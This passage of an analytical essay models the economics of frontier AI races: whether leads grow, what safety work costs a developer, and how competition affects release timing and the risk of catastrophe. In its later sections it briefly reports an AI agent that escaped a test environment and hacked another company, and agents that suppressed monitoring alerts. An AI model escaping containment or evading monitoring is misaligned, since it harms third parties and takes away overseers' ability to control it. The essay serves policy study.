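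A steady relative gap doesn't show that θ is 1 either, unless the two developers have equal resources. A developer that is slower in every generation, perhaps because it has fewer chips, would keep falling further behind if θ were 1. If its gap stays the same, the gap carried over from earlier generations must shrink by as much as each new slowdown adds, so θ is below 1.

### AI that speeds up AI research

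The best evidence on direct feedback, the help that a developer's current models give in building the next one, comes from one company, Anthropic. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the main estimate is public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

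These numbers allow a rough estimate of direct feedback. Suppose that each gain in capability leads, through better help with research, to a further gain d times as large in the next generation. That gain leads to another, d² times as large as the first, and so on. If d is below 1, progress eventually settles at

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d)

times its old pace. If AI causes 80 percent of a 90 percent acceleration, it has multiplied the pace by 1.72, which makes d about 0.4. METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 give 0.2 and 0.6. The estimate would be higher if the feedback is too recent to have had its full effect. If it had operated for only two generations, d would be about 0.48.

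Researchers' own experience suggests a much larger effect, but most of it doesn't reach the final model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more training compute, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and thought. If the two matter equally, the rate of finding better methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. This rises to perhaps ten times as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

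The same reasoning applies to a lag. If a slightly weaker model made researchers nine times as fast instead of ten times, better methods would arrive about 5 percent more slowly and overall progress would slow by about 4 percent.

Anthropic's figures on code are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

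There are also reasons to think METR's estimate overstates the feedback. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Rivals can adopt reasoning models too, so the acceleration they cause doesn't give any one company a growing lead.

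The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that this feedback could let the leader keep extending its lead. Choi and colleagues see a sign that the feedback has begun in Google's 2024 announcement that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code.

Acceleration alone doesn't show that a lead will grow. A follower gets the same help from its own models once they are equally good. If it has the same chips as the leader and starts two months late, it reaches every level two months late, however fast progress becomes. For the lag in months to keep growing, the leader has to use its position to gain something the follower can't get later, such as more customers or more chips. Faster progress does make each month of lag more visible to customers, though, so the lead could still grow through the revenue loop.

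### What customers do

Data from users could give leaders a lasting advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models may pull ahead by training them continuously on user feedback. Choi and colleagues argue that user data will be worth more if high-quality training text becomes scarce, as one forecast suggests. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither includes an estimate of how much a model improves when it gains 10 percent more users.

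Choi and colleagues expect switching costs to rise as AI agents learn their users' habits, because a customer who leaves must train a new system and may have to rebuild the software around it. Higher switching costs help whoever signs up customers first, but they also protect the restrained developer, whose existing customers are unlikely to leave over a delay of 18 days.

The protection is weak in a market growing this fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. At 8-fold growth, this year's revenue is an eighth of next year's, so most of next year's is still to be won, from new customers or from existing ones deciding where to expand.

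Todd's figures also show that a revenue lead can shrink quickly. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company with a quarter of its rival's revenue catches up in about 16 months. Being bigger didn't secure OpenAI's lead. But if Anthropic grew faster because customers preferred its models, then customers respond strongly to quality, which would raise θ.

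Some academic evidence on switching comes from *Demand for LLMs* (2025), in which the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models through one connection. Use of a new model rose quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some new models took business from rivals, while others mainly attracted new use, and many applications used several models at once.

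A customer with several suppliers can move part of its work to a better model almost immediately, so a lagging developer quickly loses some business. It rarely loses the whole account, and it can win the work back with its next release. Using several suppliers therefore makes sales more sensitive to quality and makes lost sales easier to recover. OpenRouter data probably overstate both effects, since its users have chosen a marketplace that makes switching easy.

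### Buying compute ahead of revenue

Outside capital weakens the link between revenue and compute spending. Suppose a developer expects 100 in revenue, raises another 50 from investors and spends all of it on compute. If revenue comes in 10 percent low and the investors still provide 50, compute spending falls from 150 to 140, or 6.7 percent. The spending response is then 0.67 instead of 1, and it would be zero if investors made up the whole shortfall.

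If investors instead take the disappointing sales as a warning and provide only 35, compute falls to 125. A 10 percent loss of revenue then causes a 17 percent loss of compute, so the spending response is 1.67.

Long contracts delay either outcome. This is one reason to expect a spending response well below 1 over a generation or two, and a less predictable response after that.

### How far behind the followers are

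The longest public record of catch-up concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score and when the weights of an open model with the same score were released. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 days for Amazon Ergo in December 2026.

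A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Estimates of the average lag are therefore a little longer than release-day lags. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on its capability index, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, or 7 points. On this evidence, the gap has widened slightly, if at all.

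Other measurements disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that it peaked a month earlier, at almost ten months, and then narrowed to between two and three and a half months. The estimates depend partly on which older model is treated as equal to a newer one. SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. yaroslavvb matches it to Claude 3 Opus, an even older model.

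Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I would not rely on this projection, but the narrowing gap fits a θ below 1.

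Open models' lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Even the longer lags imply substantial spillovers. Suppose an open-weight developer always has a quarter of the leaders' research compute. Under the square-root rule, that alone would give it half their capability, which puts it a year behind if capability doubles every year. Direct feedback of 0.4 would widen the gap. Spillovers would have to close about 70 percent of the gap in each generation to keep the developer only four months behind, and about 40 percent to keep it nine months behind.

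Some of this probably comes from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and some from published methods and staff changing employers. The lag figures can't show how much each contributes. Anthropic evidently thinks that knowledge alone is valuable to competitors, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

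Falling costs help followers too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, matching what the leader offered four months ago costs less than half what it did then. The estimate covers the cost of using models, so it is only indirect evidence on the cost of building them. Falling costs also limit what a follower can charge, because its competitors can supply the older level of quality just as cheaply.

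Gan sets a limit on delay using two estimates for countries from the AI Futures Project. The project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Both estimates are judgments, not measurements. Together they imply that the rival would take about twelve months to cover ground that took the leader four to eight, which is between a third and two thirds of the leader's speed. At that speed, the rival would fall another four to eight months behind every year if the leader kept going. Open-weight models have not fallen behind at anything close to that rate. Either a year is a cautious estimate, or followers move faster when they have a leader to copy.

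### A range for θ

The table combines these links into three cases. The direct feedback comes from METR's figures, while the customer responses are mostly guesses. Leakage through spillovers is set lower than the open-weight record suggests, because a developer a few weeks behind has less to copy when its rivals' newest models may not be public yet.

| | Leads fade fast | Middle case | Leads grow |
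|---|---|---|---|
| Customer response | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Spending response | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Research response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct feedback | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Leakage | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **θ** | **0.18** | **0.63** | **1.28** |
| Restrained developer's capability after 3 generations | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| After 10 generations | 97% | 91% | 21% |

The evidence is therefore consistent with a θ from about 0.2 to 1.3, and most of it fits a value below 1. If capability doubles every year, the restrained developer in the middle case is a little over five weeks behind after three generations and never falls two months behind. In the last column, it is almost three months behind after three generations. The two cases differ by only about six or seven weeks at that point, so they are hard to distinguish with a few years of public data.

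### Why automated research could be different

The record of catch-up comes from a period when people did most of the research and companies released their best models fairly soon. Both conditions are changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see from its public models alone, and that adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Rivals can't distil models that a company keeps internal. Staff who leave may also take less knowledge with them once AI systems make most of the discoveries.

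Leakage could therefore fall just as direct feedback rises. Starting from the middle case, θ reaches 1 if leakage drops to 10 percent and direct feedback rises to about 0.6, a value within METR's range. Feedback could rise further. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, d would be at least 1 and the pace would never settle.

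A shortage of compute for experiments might prevent this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. In one of their two models, labour substitutes well for compute, so better AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour substitutes poorly. Direct feedback would then be limited, and a lagging developer would have more reason to worry about its revenue, which pays for the chips.

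### Data that would narrow the range

Dated scores for several developers' internal models would show whether leads are growing without the public seeing it. Repeating METR's measurement every six months would also help. If the pace levels off at about twice the old rate, that would suggest direct feedback of roughly 0.4, and if it keeps climbing, a value near or above 1.

The most useful data on customers would be each account's spending in the weeks before and after a rival's release, and how much of any lost spending returned after the developer's own next release. Cloud companies that sell several developers' models probably have these records. Financing is harder to study because few frontier developers have missed their revenue targets badly enough to show how investors react.

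A developer could also measure direct feedback experimentally by giving some of its research teams only models from six months earlier. If capability doubles every year, those models are 71 percent as capable as the current ones. The teams using them would work about 13 percent more slowly if direct feedback is 0.4, and 29 percent if it is 1.

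## Counting what safety work earns or saves

Extra safety work can also earn or save money, which the estimates so far have almost entirely left out. Customers may pay for a more reliable model, and accidents and legal penalties become rarer. A regulator that has to approve new models may also need less time. The developer's net safety tax is the value of the time it loses minus these private benefits. If the benefits are larger, the net tax is negative, and the developer would do the work even if it cared only about profit.

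### The break-even condition

With everything measured as a percentage of the developer's expected value, extra safety work pays for itself if

extra sales + (fall in the chance of an incident × its cost to the developer) > value of the time lost

With Gan's κ of 0.075, losing 18 days costs the restrained developer about 1.5 percent of its value. Suppose that customers who want reliability add 0.5 percent, and that the extra work cuts the chance of a serious incident by 5 percentage points. If such an incident would cost the developer a fifth of its value, the lower risk is worth 1 percent, and the developer breaks even. With a κ of 1, the same delay costs 18 percent, and these benefits would cover only a twelfth of the loss.

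Faster approval would shorten the delay. If a regulator cleared the safer model a week sooner, the restrained developer would be 11 days late instead of 18, and its loss at a κ of 0.075 would fall to about 0.9 percent. This benefit exists only where a model needs approval before release, and nobody seems to have measured it for AI.

### Release now or test first?

Choi and colleagues model one part of this tradeoff, the decision whether to release an AI now or test it first. Their model has two periods. The AI is either safe or unsafe, and the firm doesn't know which. A safe AI earns a profit in every period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm then pays a liability and withdraws it. If the firm waits, it spends the first period beta testing the AI before public release. The test never flags a safe AI as unsafe, but it may miss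 an unsafe one.

If both periods count equally, a firm without rivals does better to wait when

chance of being unsafe × chance that the test detects it × liability > chance of being safe × one period's profit

The left side is the liability that testing avoids, and the right side is the profit the firm gives up by waiting. Suppose the profit is 100 a period, the liability is 500, and the AI has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A perfect test saves 100 on average and waiting costs 80, so the firm waits. If the liability were below 400, the firm would release the AI immediately.

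### Why competition can cause premature release

Choi and colleagues then add an identical rival. Firms on the market together split it and any liability equally. But if one firm releases first and its AI is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives, because of advantages such as user data and switching costs. The two firms' risks may also be correlated, because AI developers use similar methods and may share flaws.

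The table applies the model's formulas to the numbers above. It assumes perfect correlation, so either both AIs are safe or neither is.

| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's expected profit with a perfect test, if the first mover keeps 80% | Firm's expected profit with a test that detects 85% of unsafe AIs, if the first mover keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 30 | 30 |
| Firm releases now, rival waits | 44 | 24 |
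| Firm waits, rival releases now | 16 | 36 |
| Both wait | 40 | 26 |

With the perfect test, each firm would earn 40 if both waited. But each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release untested AIs and earn 30 each. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If only one firm releases now, it expects to lose 20 in the first period, because its expected liability of 100 exceeds its expected profit of 80. It accepts the loss because holding 80 percent of the later market rather than 50 percent is worth 24 on average.

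If the first mover kept only 70 percent of the market, releasing first would earn it 36, less than the 40 it would earn if both firms waited. Each firm would then wait if its rival waited and release if its rival released, so both might still release too early for fear that the other would. At 60 percent, each would wait whatever the other did.

Correlated risks make the race worse. A head start matters most when the rival's AI also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the rival never competes for the later market. If the risks were independent, the gain from going first would fall from 24 to about 19, just below the first-period loss. Raising the liability from 500 to more than 640 would also help, because each firm would then wait even if its rival didn't.

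### Waiting for the rival to go first

The last column of the table shows the opposite problem. The test is less reliable, and a firm that releases second still gets 45 percent of the market. Because the two AIs share the same flaws, a firm can learn for certain whether its own AI is safe from its rival's release. It earns 36 without risk if it lets the rival release first, and 30 if both release at the same time. If the rival also waits, the firm still earns slightly more by waiting than by releasing first.

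Both firms therefore wait and earn 26 each, although they would earn 30 each if both released now. Waiting saves them less than it would save a single firm because they test separately, and both tests catch a shared flaw only 72 percent of the time.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' profits. Suppose customers gain as much from a safe AI as the firms earn. Society is then better off if both firms wait, provided a catastrophe would cause more than about 1,100 in total harm, of which the firms would pay 500.

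Waiting can be profitable even if a firm learns nothing about its own AI from its rival's release. When the risk is high and going first brings little advantage, a firm may wait in the hope that an accident will remove its rival and leave it with the whole market.

### What this means for a lone cautious developer

A firm that waits while its rival releases loses almost half its expected profit in the first case and gains a fifth in the second. Waiting therefore costs the firm little, or even raises its profit, if latecomers can still win customers and a rival's release exposes flaws that the firm's own tests would miss.

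The restrained developer's delay is probably too short for it to learn much this way. In eighteen days it would learn of a flaw that customers find at once, but not one that takes months to surface. The model also assumes that everybody learns whether a released AI was safe. Developers sometimes share such lessons. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports. Competitors could learn from those reports for free, but a company may keep a less conspicuous failure to itself.

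Demand for safety can even favour the less cautious firm. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's larger market share may partly reflect a premium for safe technology, because by the second period its AI has been in use without an accident, while the latecomer's has only passed a test.

The model leaves out spending on safety research, so it can't show how much the restrained developer gains from making its models safer. It also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe AI ends the harm. If the harm continued, a firm would gain nothing from learning about the flaw early, and releasing first would be less attractive.

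### Who bears the harm

A firm in this model weighs its liability, not the total harm. It also ignores what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Choi and colleagues find that a firm without rivals makes the socially best choice when

liability = total harm ÷ (1 + customers' gain per unit of profit)

If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the right liability is half the total harm. No liability rule can make a company pay that much for the worst catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

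When an accident harms only the developer that causes it, a more careful developer gains an advantage over its rivals. Suppose each of the three developers has a 5 percent chance of an accident that would ruin it alone, and the restrained developer halves its risk. It then has a 97.5 percent chance of surviving, compared with 95 percent for each rival.

If an accident by any of the three developers would ruin them all, the restrained developer's chance of surviving rises from 85.7 to 88.0 percent. Its rivals' chances rise by the same amount without the 18-day delay. The restrained developer still benefits from its own care, but gains no advantage over them to offset the delay, and it earns nothing for protecting its rivals and the public. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that, in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities) even when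 reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

### Do buyers reward safety?

There seems to be no published study of whether companies pay more for AI from a safer developer. The closest evidence comes from surveys of individuals, such as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people what they would pay for AI agents to help with various tasks. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay. Each one-unit rise in trust multiplied the odds of being willing to pay monthly by 1.52, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant effect on the amount. The median amounts were small, ranging from $2 a month for mental health support to $8.99 for help at work.

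A reputation for safety might therefore attract more customers without letting a developer charge more. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, not in one developer over another, and people who trust AI may simply expect it to be more useful.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used a method that could estimate how much customers would pay for safety. Respondents chose between two hypothetical subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. This experiment tested only privacy and advertising, but a similar one could vary the developer's record of incidents. The paper also found that almost all respondents had heard of ChatGPT but more than a fifth had not heard of Anthropic's Claude,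 which matters because a reputation for safety does little to attract customers who don't know the company.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents chose between possible rules for AI, and making safety the objective raised a rule's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. The effect varied from about 1 point in one country to 22 in another. But respondents paid nothing to choose a rule, and someone may want every developer to be safe without being willing to pay extra for one that is. The result is therefore better evidence that citizens support a common rule than that customers would pay more for a developer that does extra safety work on its own.

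### What incidents have cost so far

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16, 2026. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents", so the company's legal exposure may go well beyond this one hack.

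In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*). Florida had already sued in June, and the company also faces dozens of private suits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

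The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to 50 pages and that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

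| | Costs already incurred | Costs only threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | Investigation, published reports, stronger safeguards, legal defence | Loss of profits, court-ordered changes to the business |
| Eight states' lawsuits | Legal defence | Financial penalties, court-ordered safeguards |
| FTC investigation | Answering subpoenas, executives' time | Significant further costs, changes to models |

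The amounts of the costs already incurred are not public, and the potentially large costs are still only threats. Cases against the social media company Meta give a rough idea of how large they could be. Levy reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that a similar consumer protection strategy won $942 million from the company.

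Even the larger sum, $18 billion, would rarely justify restraint by itself. It is 1.8 percent of the value of a developer worth $1 trillion, so to make up for a 1.5 percent loss, the extra safety work would have to cut the chance of such a bill by 83 percentage points. Court orders could matter more than fines, since an order that held up a release for a month would delay a developer longer than the extra safety work does.

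The FTC investigation also provides little evidence that regulators will go easier on careful companies. Choi and colleagues describe Anthropic as known for its strong commitment to safety. Yet it received one of the first two subpoenas and is the only company the agency has named as a target of its demands for testimony. According to Curi, Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

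### What buyers can't see

When safety work succeeds, often nothing happens, so customers can't easily tell a careful developer from a lucky one. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. A customer who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either should be only 51 percent confident that it is careful after one year without an incident, and 57 percent after five. An incident in the first year would lower that confidence to 33 percent. Customers therefore have much better grounds for punishing incidents than for rewarding precautions, and they will sometimes punish a careful developer that was unlucky.

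Customers have trouble checking what a developer tells them about its precautions. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. If the allegation is true, customers have reason to doubt other developers' assurances too, including honest ones.

Many incidents also don't affect the customers who would have to punish the developer by leaving. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test and harmed another company, so a business that used OpenAI's models to write code had little commercial reason to leave. The same business would have noticed at once if a model had ignored its instructions or deleted its files. The market is therefore likely to reward safety work that improves the product much more than research into the dangers of future models.

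Courts and regulators can reward work that customers never see, because they can demand internal documents. But the legal risk may also discourage openness, since a developer that looks for safety problems and reports them may be giving evidence to the people who sue it. Bonta's case, for example, cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

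## Adding a catastrophe that would ruin every developer

When one developer's accident can ruin all three, extra care protects a developer's own business, even though it gives no advantage over rivals. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to slow down, though a weaker one than the three would have if they decided together.

### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's race model, using a powerful AI model adds hazard every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds hazard with every step forward. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both hazards. At the normal rate, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been.

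A developer that slows down therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but also spends more months there. To compare the two effects, Gan uses cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. If the cumulative hazard is H, the chance of survival is e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. When developers put half their compute into research, a month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure, a net reduction of a little over 8 points.

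In this model, the only reason to go slower is to use the time to learn from safety research. If that research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### When a racing developer accepts a delay

Gan's condition for accepting one more month of delay uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a month, the fall in cumulative hazard if every developer arrived a month later.
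- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the percentage by which a month's wait lowers the value of a payoff.
- κ is the decisiveness of the contest.
- π is the prize's share of all the value at stake.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Suppose one developer arrives a month later and its rivals keep to their plans. It causes only 1/N of the hazard, so cumulative hazard falls by V/N instead of V. Everything the developer owns depends on survival, so its expected value rises by about V/N.
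2. The delay lowers the value of its payoff by r. It also lowers its chance of winning by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), which is the slope of the contest function when all developers are level. The prize is worth Nπ times the developer's expected value, so this second loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N.
3. The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the losses, so V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

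V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. The right-hand side is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

A common rule delays all three developers equally, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and the rule covers the whole hazard instead of a third of it. A month of delay is worthwhile if V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. The three would jointly accept a month of delay that cut cumulative hazard by 0.3 percentage points, while a racing developer would turn down one that cut it by 8.

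The table shows where developers end up under four sets of incentives. Two are hypothetical cases that each remove one cause of the race and leave the other.

| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
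| Racing, but a lottery assigns the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule here is close to a halt. It maximises the developers' expected profits and does not account for customers, who would wait almost six years for the most advanced models. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

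### How much to blame the prize

These figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan fitted κ to an assumed research share of 50 percent, so the 7.5 of the 8.3 points attributed to the contest are what the other causes left unexplained.

Developers that thought catastrophe less likely would need a smaller prize to make them race. In Gan's lower case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing developer needs a hazard reduction of only 1.7 percent to accept a month's delay, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the shared hazard are enough, without any prize, to make developers race at least as fast as assumed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a race at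 full speed, but a developer that shared the researchers' view would race this fast even without a prize.

The contest's share of the added risk also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead first counts all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent. In the lower case, its share is 69 percent when the contest is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second,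 and 44 percent on average.

### More safety work with speed left free

In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no penalties and no limit on development speed. Gan estimated what such an agreement could achieve if it led every developer to do more safety research.

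If research stayed at 50 percent, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 10 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 65 percent. But safer models make speed less dangerous, so the developers raise their research shares to 59 percent and the chance falls only to 67.5 percent. With a safety share of 25 percent, they put all the remaining compute into research and the chance is 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to that same safety share would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

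Complete openness would slow the race even without an imposed limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, each one's research would advance every developer's models, so nobody could get ahead. Gan finds that developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model doesn't include.

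### What this does for the restrained developer

The restrained developer's 1.5 percent loss from arriving 18 days late was calculated from the prize alone. When the shared catastrophe is included, the delay also lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.016, which raises the developer's expected value by 1.6 percent and roughly cancels the loss. The two effects must nearly cancel because κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium, and a small change in speed near an equilibrium has almost no effect on a developer's expected value.

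Doubling the safety share has a much larger effect. Under Gan's assumptions, the developer learns about safety 21 percent faster. If its rivals keep their plans and it doesn't share its findings, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 28.4 percent, according to the formulas. This raises each rival's expected value by about 14 percent and the restrained developer's by about 12 percent, even after the delay.

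Extra safety work leaves the developer better off in this scenario unless κ is above about 0.64, a value at which a one-month head start nearly doubles the odds of winning. In the lower case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and κ still at 0.075, the gain shrinks to about 1 percent, and it disappears when κ reaches 0.13.

Real developers do not behave as if doubling safety research would make them 12 percent more valuable. They may think the danger is smaller or the research less productive than Gan assumes, and they need the compute to earn revenue. The estimate also assumes that a developer's own safety work reduces the danger even when its rivals do nothing, and other models of a shared catastrophe differ on whether it does.

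### Do more rivals mean more danger?

In Gan's model, an extra competitor makes every developer race harder, because each is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. To be justified, a month's delay must reduce the hazard by 5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry as a whole towards speed. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that each firm gives more of its resources to speed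 because it has more rivals to outpace.

A year earlier, one of the three had found the opposite. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each developer choose how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in competition, but somewhere there is an unknown limit, and if even one developer crosses it, everybody is ruined. Only the loosest restrictions matter for the danger. Suppose that risk rises in proportion to looseness. Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium is then

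chance of catastrophe = 1 ÷ [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + v/N)/(αv)]

v is the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α is the exponent in Tullock's contest function, which measures decisiveness. The table uses v = 0.1 and α = 30. The two columns describe different scenarios, so only the direction of change is comparable between them.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario | Chance of catastrophe in Polborn's model |
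|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 81% | 32% |

The difference arises because a developer in Polborn's model that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises its own risk of ruin by the full amount, however many rivals it has. A small advantage, however, is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Extra competitors therefore reduce the expected gain from loosening restrictions much more than they reduce the expected loss. The result holds when v is at most 1, meaning that no developer would accept a 50-50 gamble between the prize and a catastrophe.

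Gan also tried a version in which each developer's hazard stays the same as others join. Competition then pushes developers towards speed most strongly when there are three of them and less strongly when there are more, so research shares can fall. Total danger still rose with every added developer, up to five, the most Gan tested, because more systems could fail.

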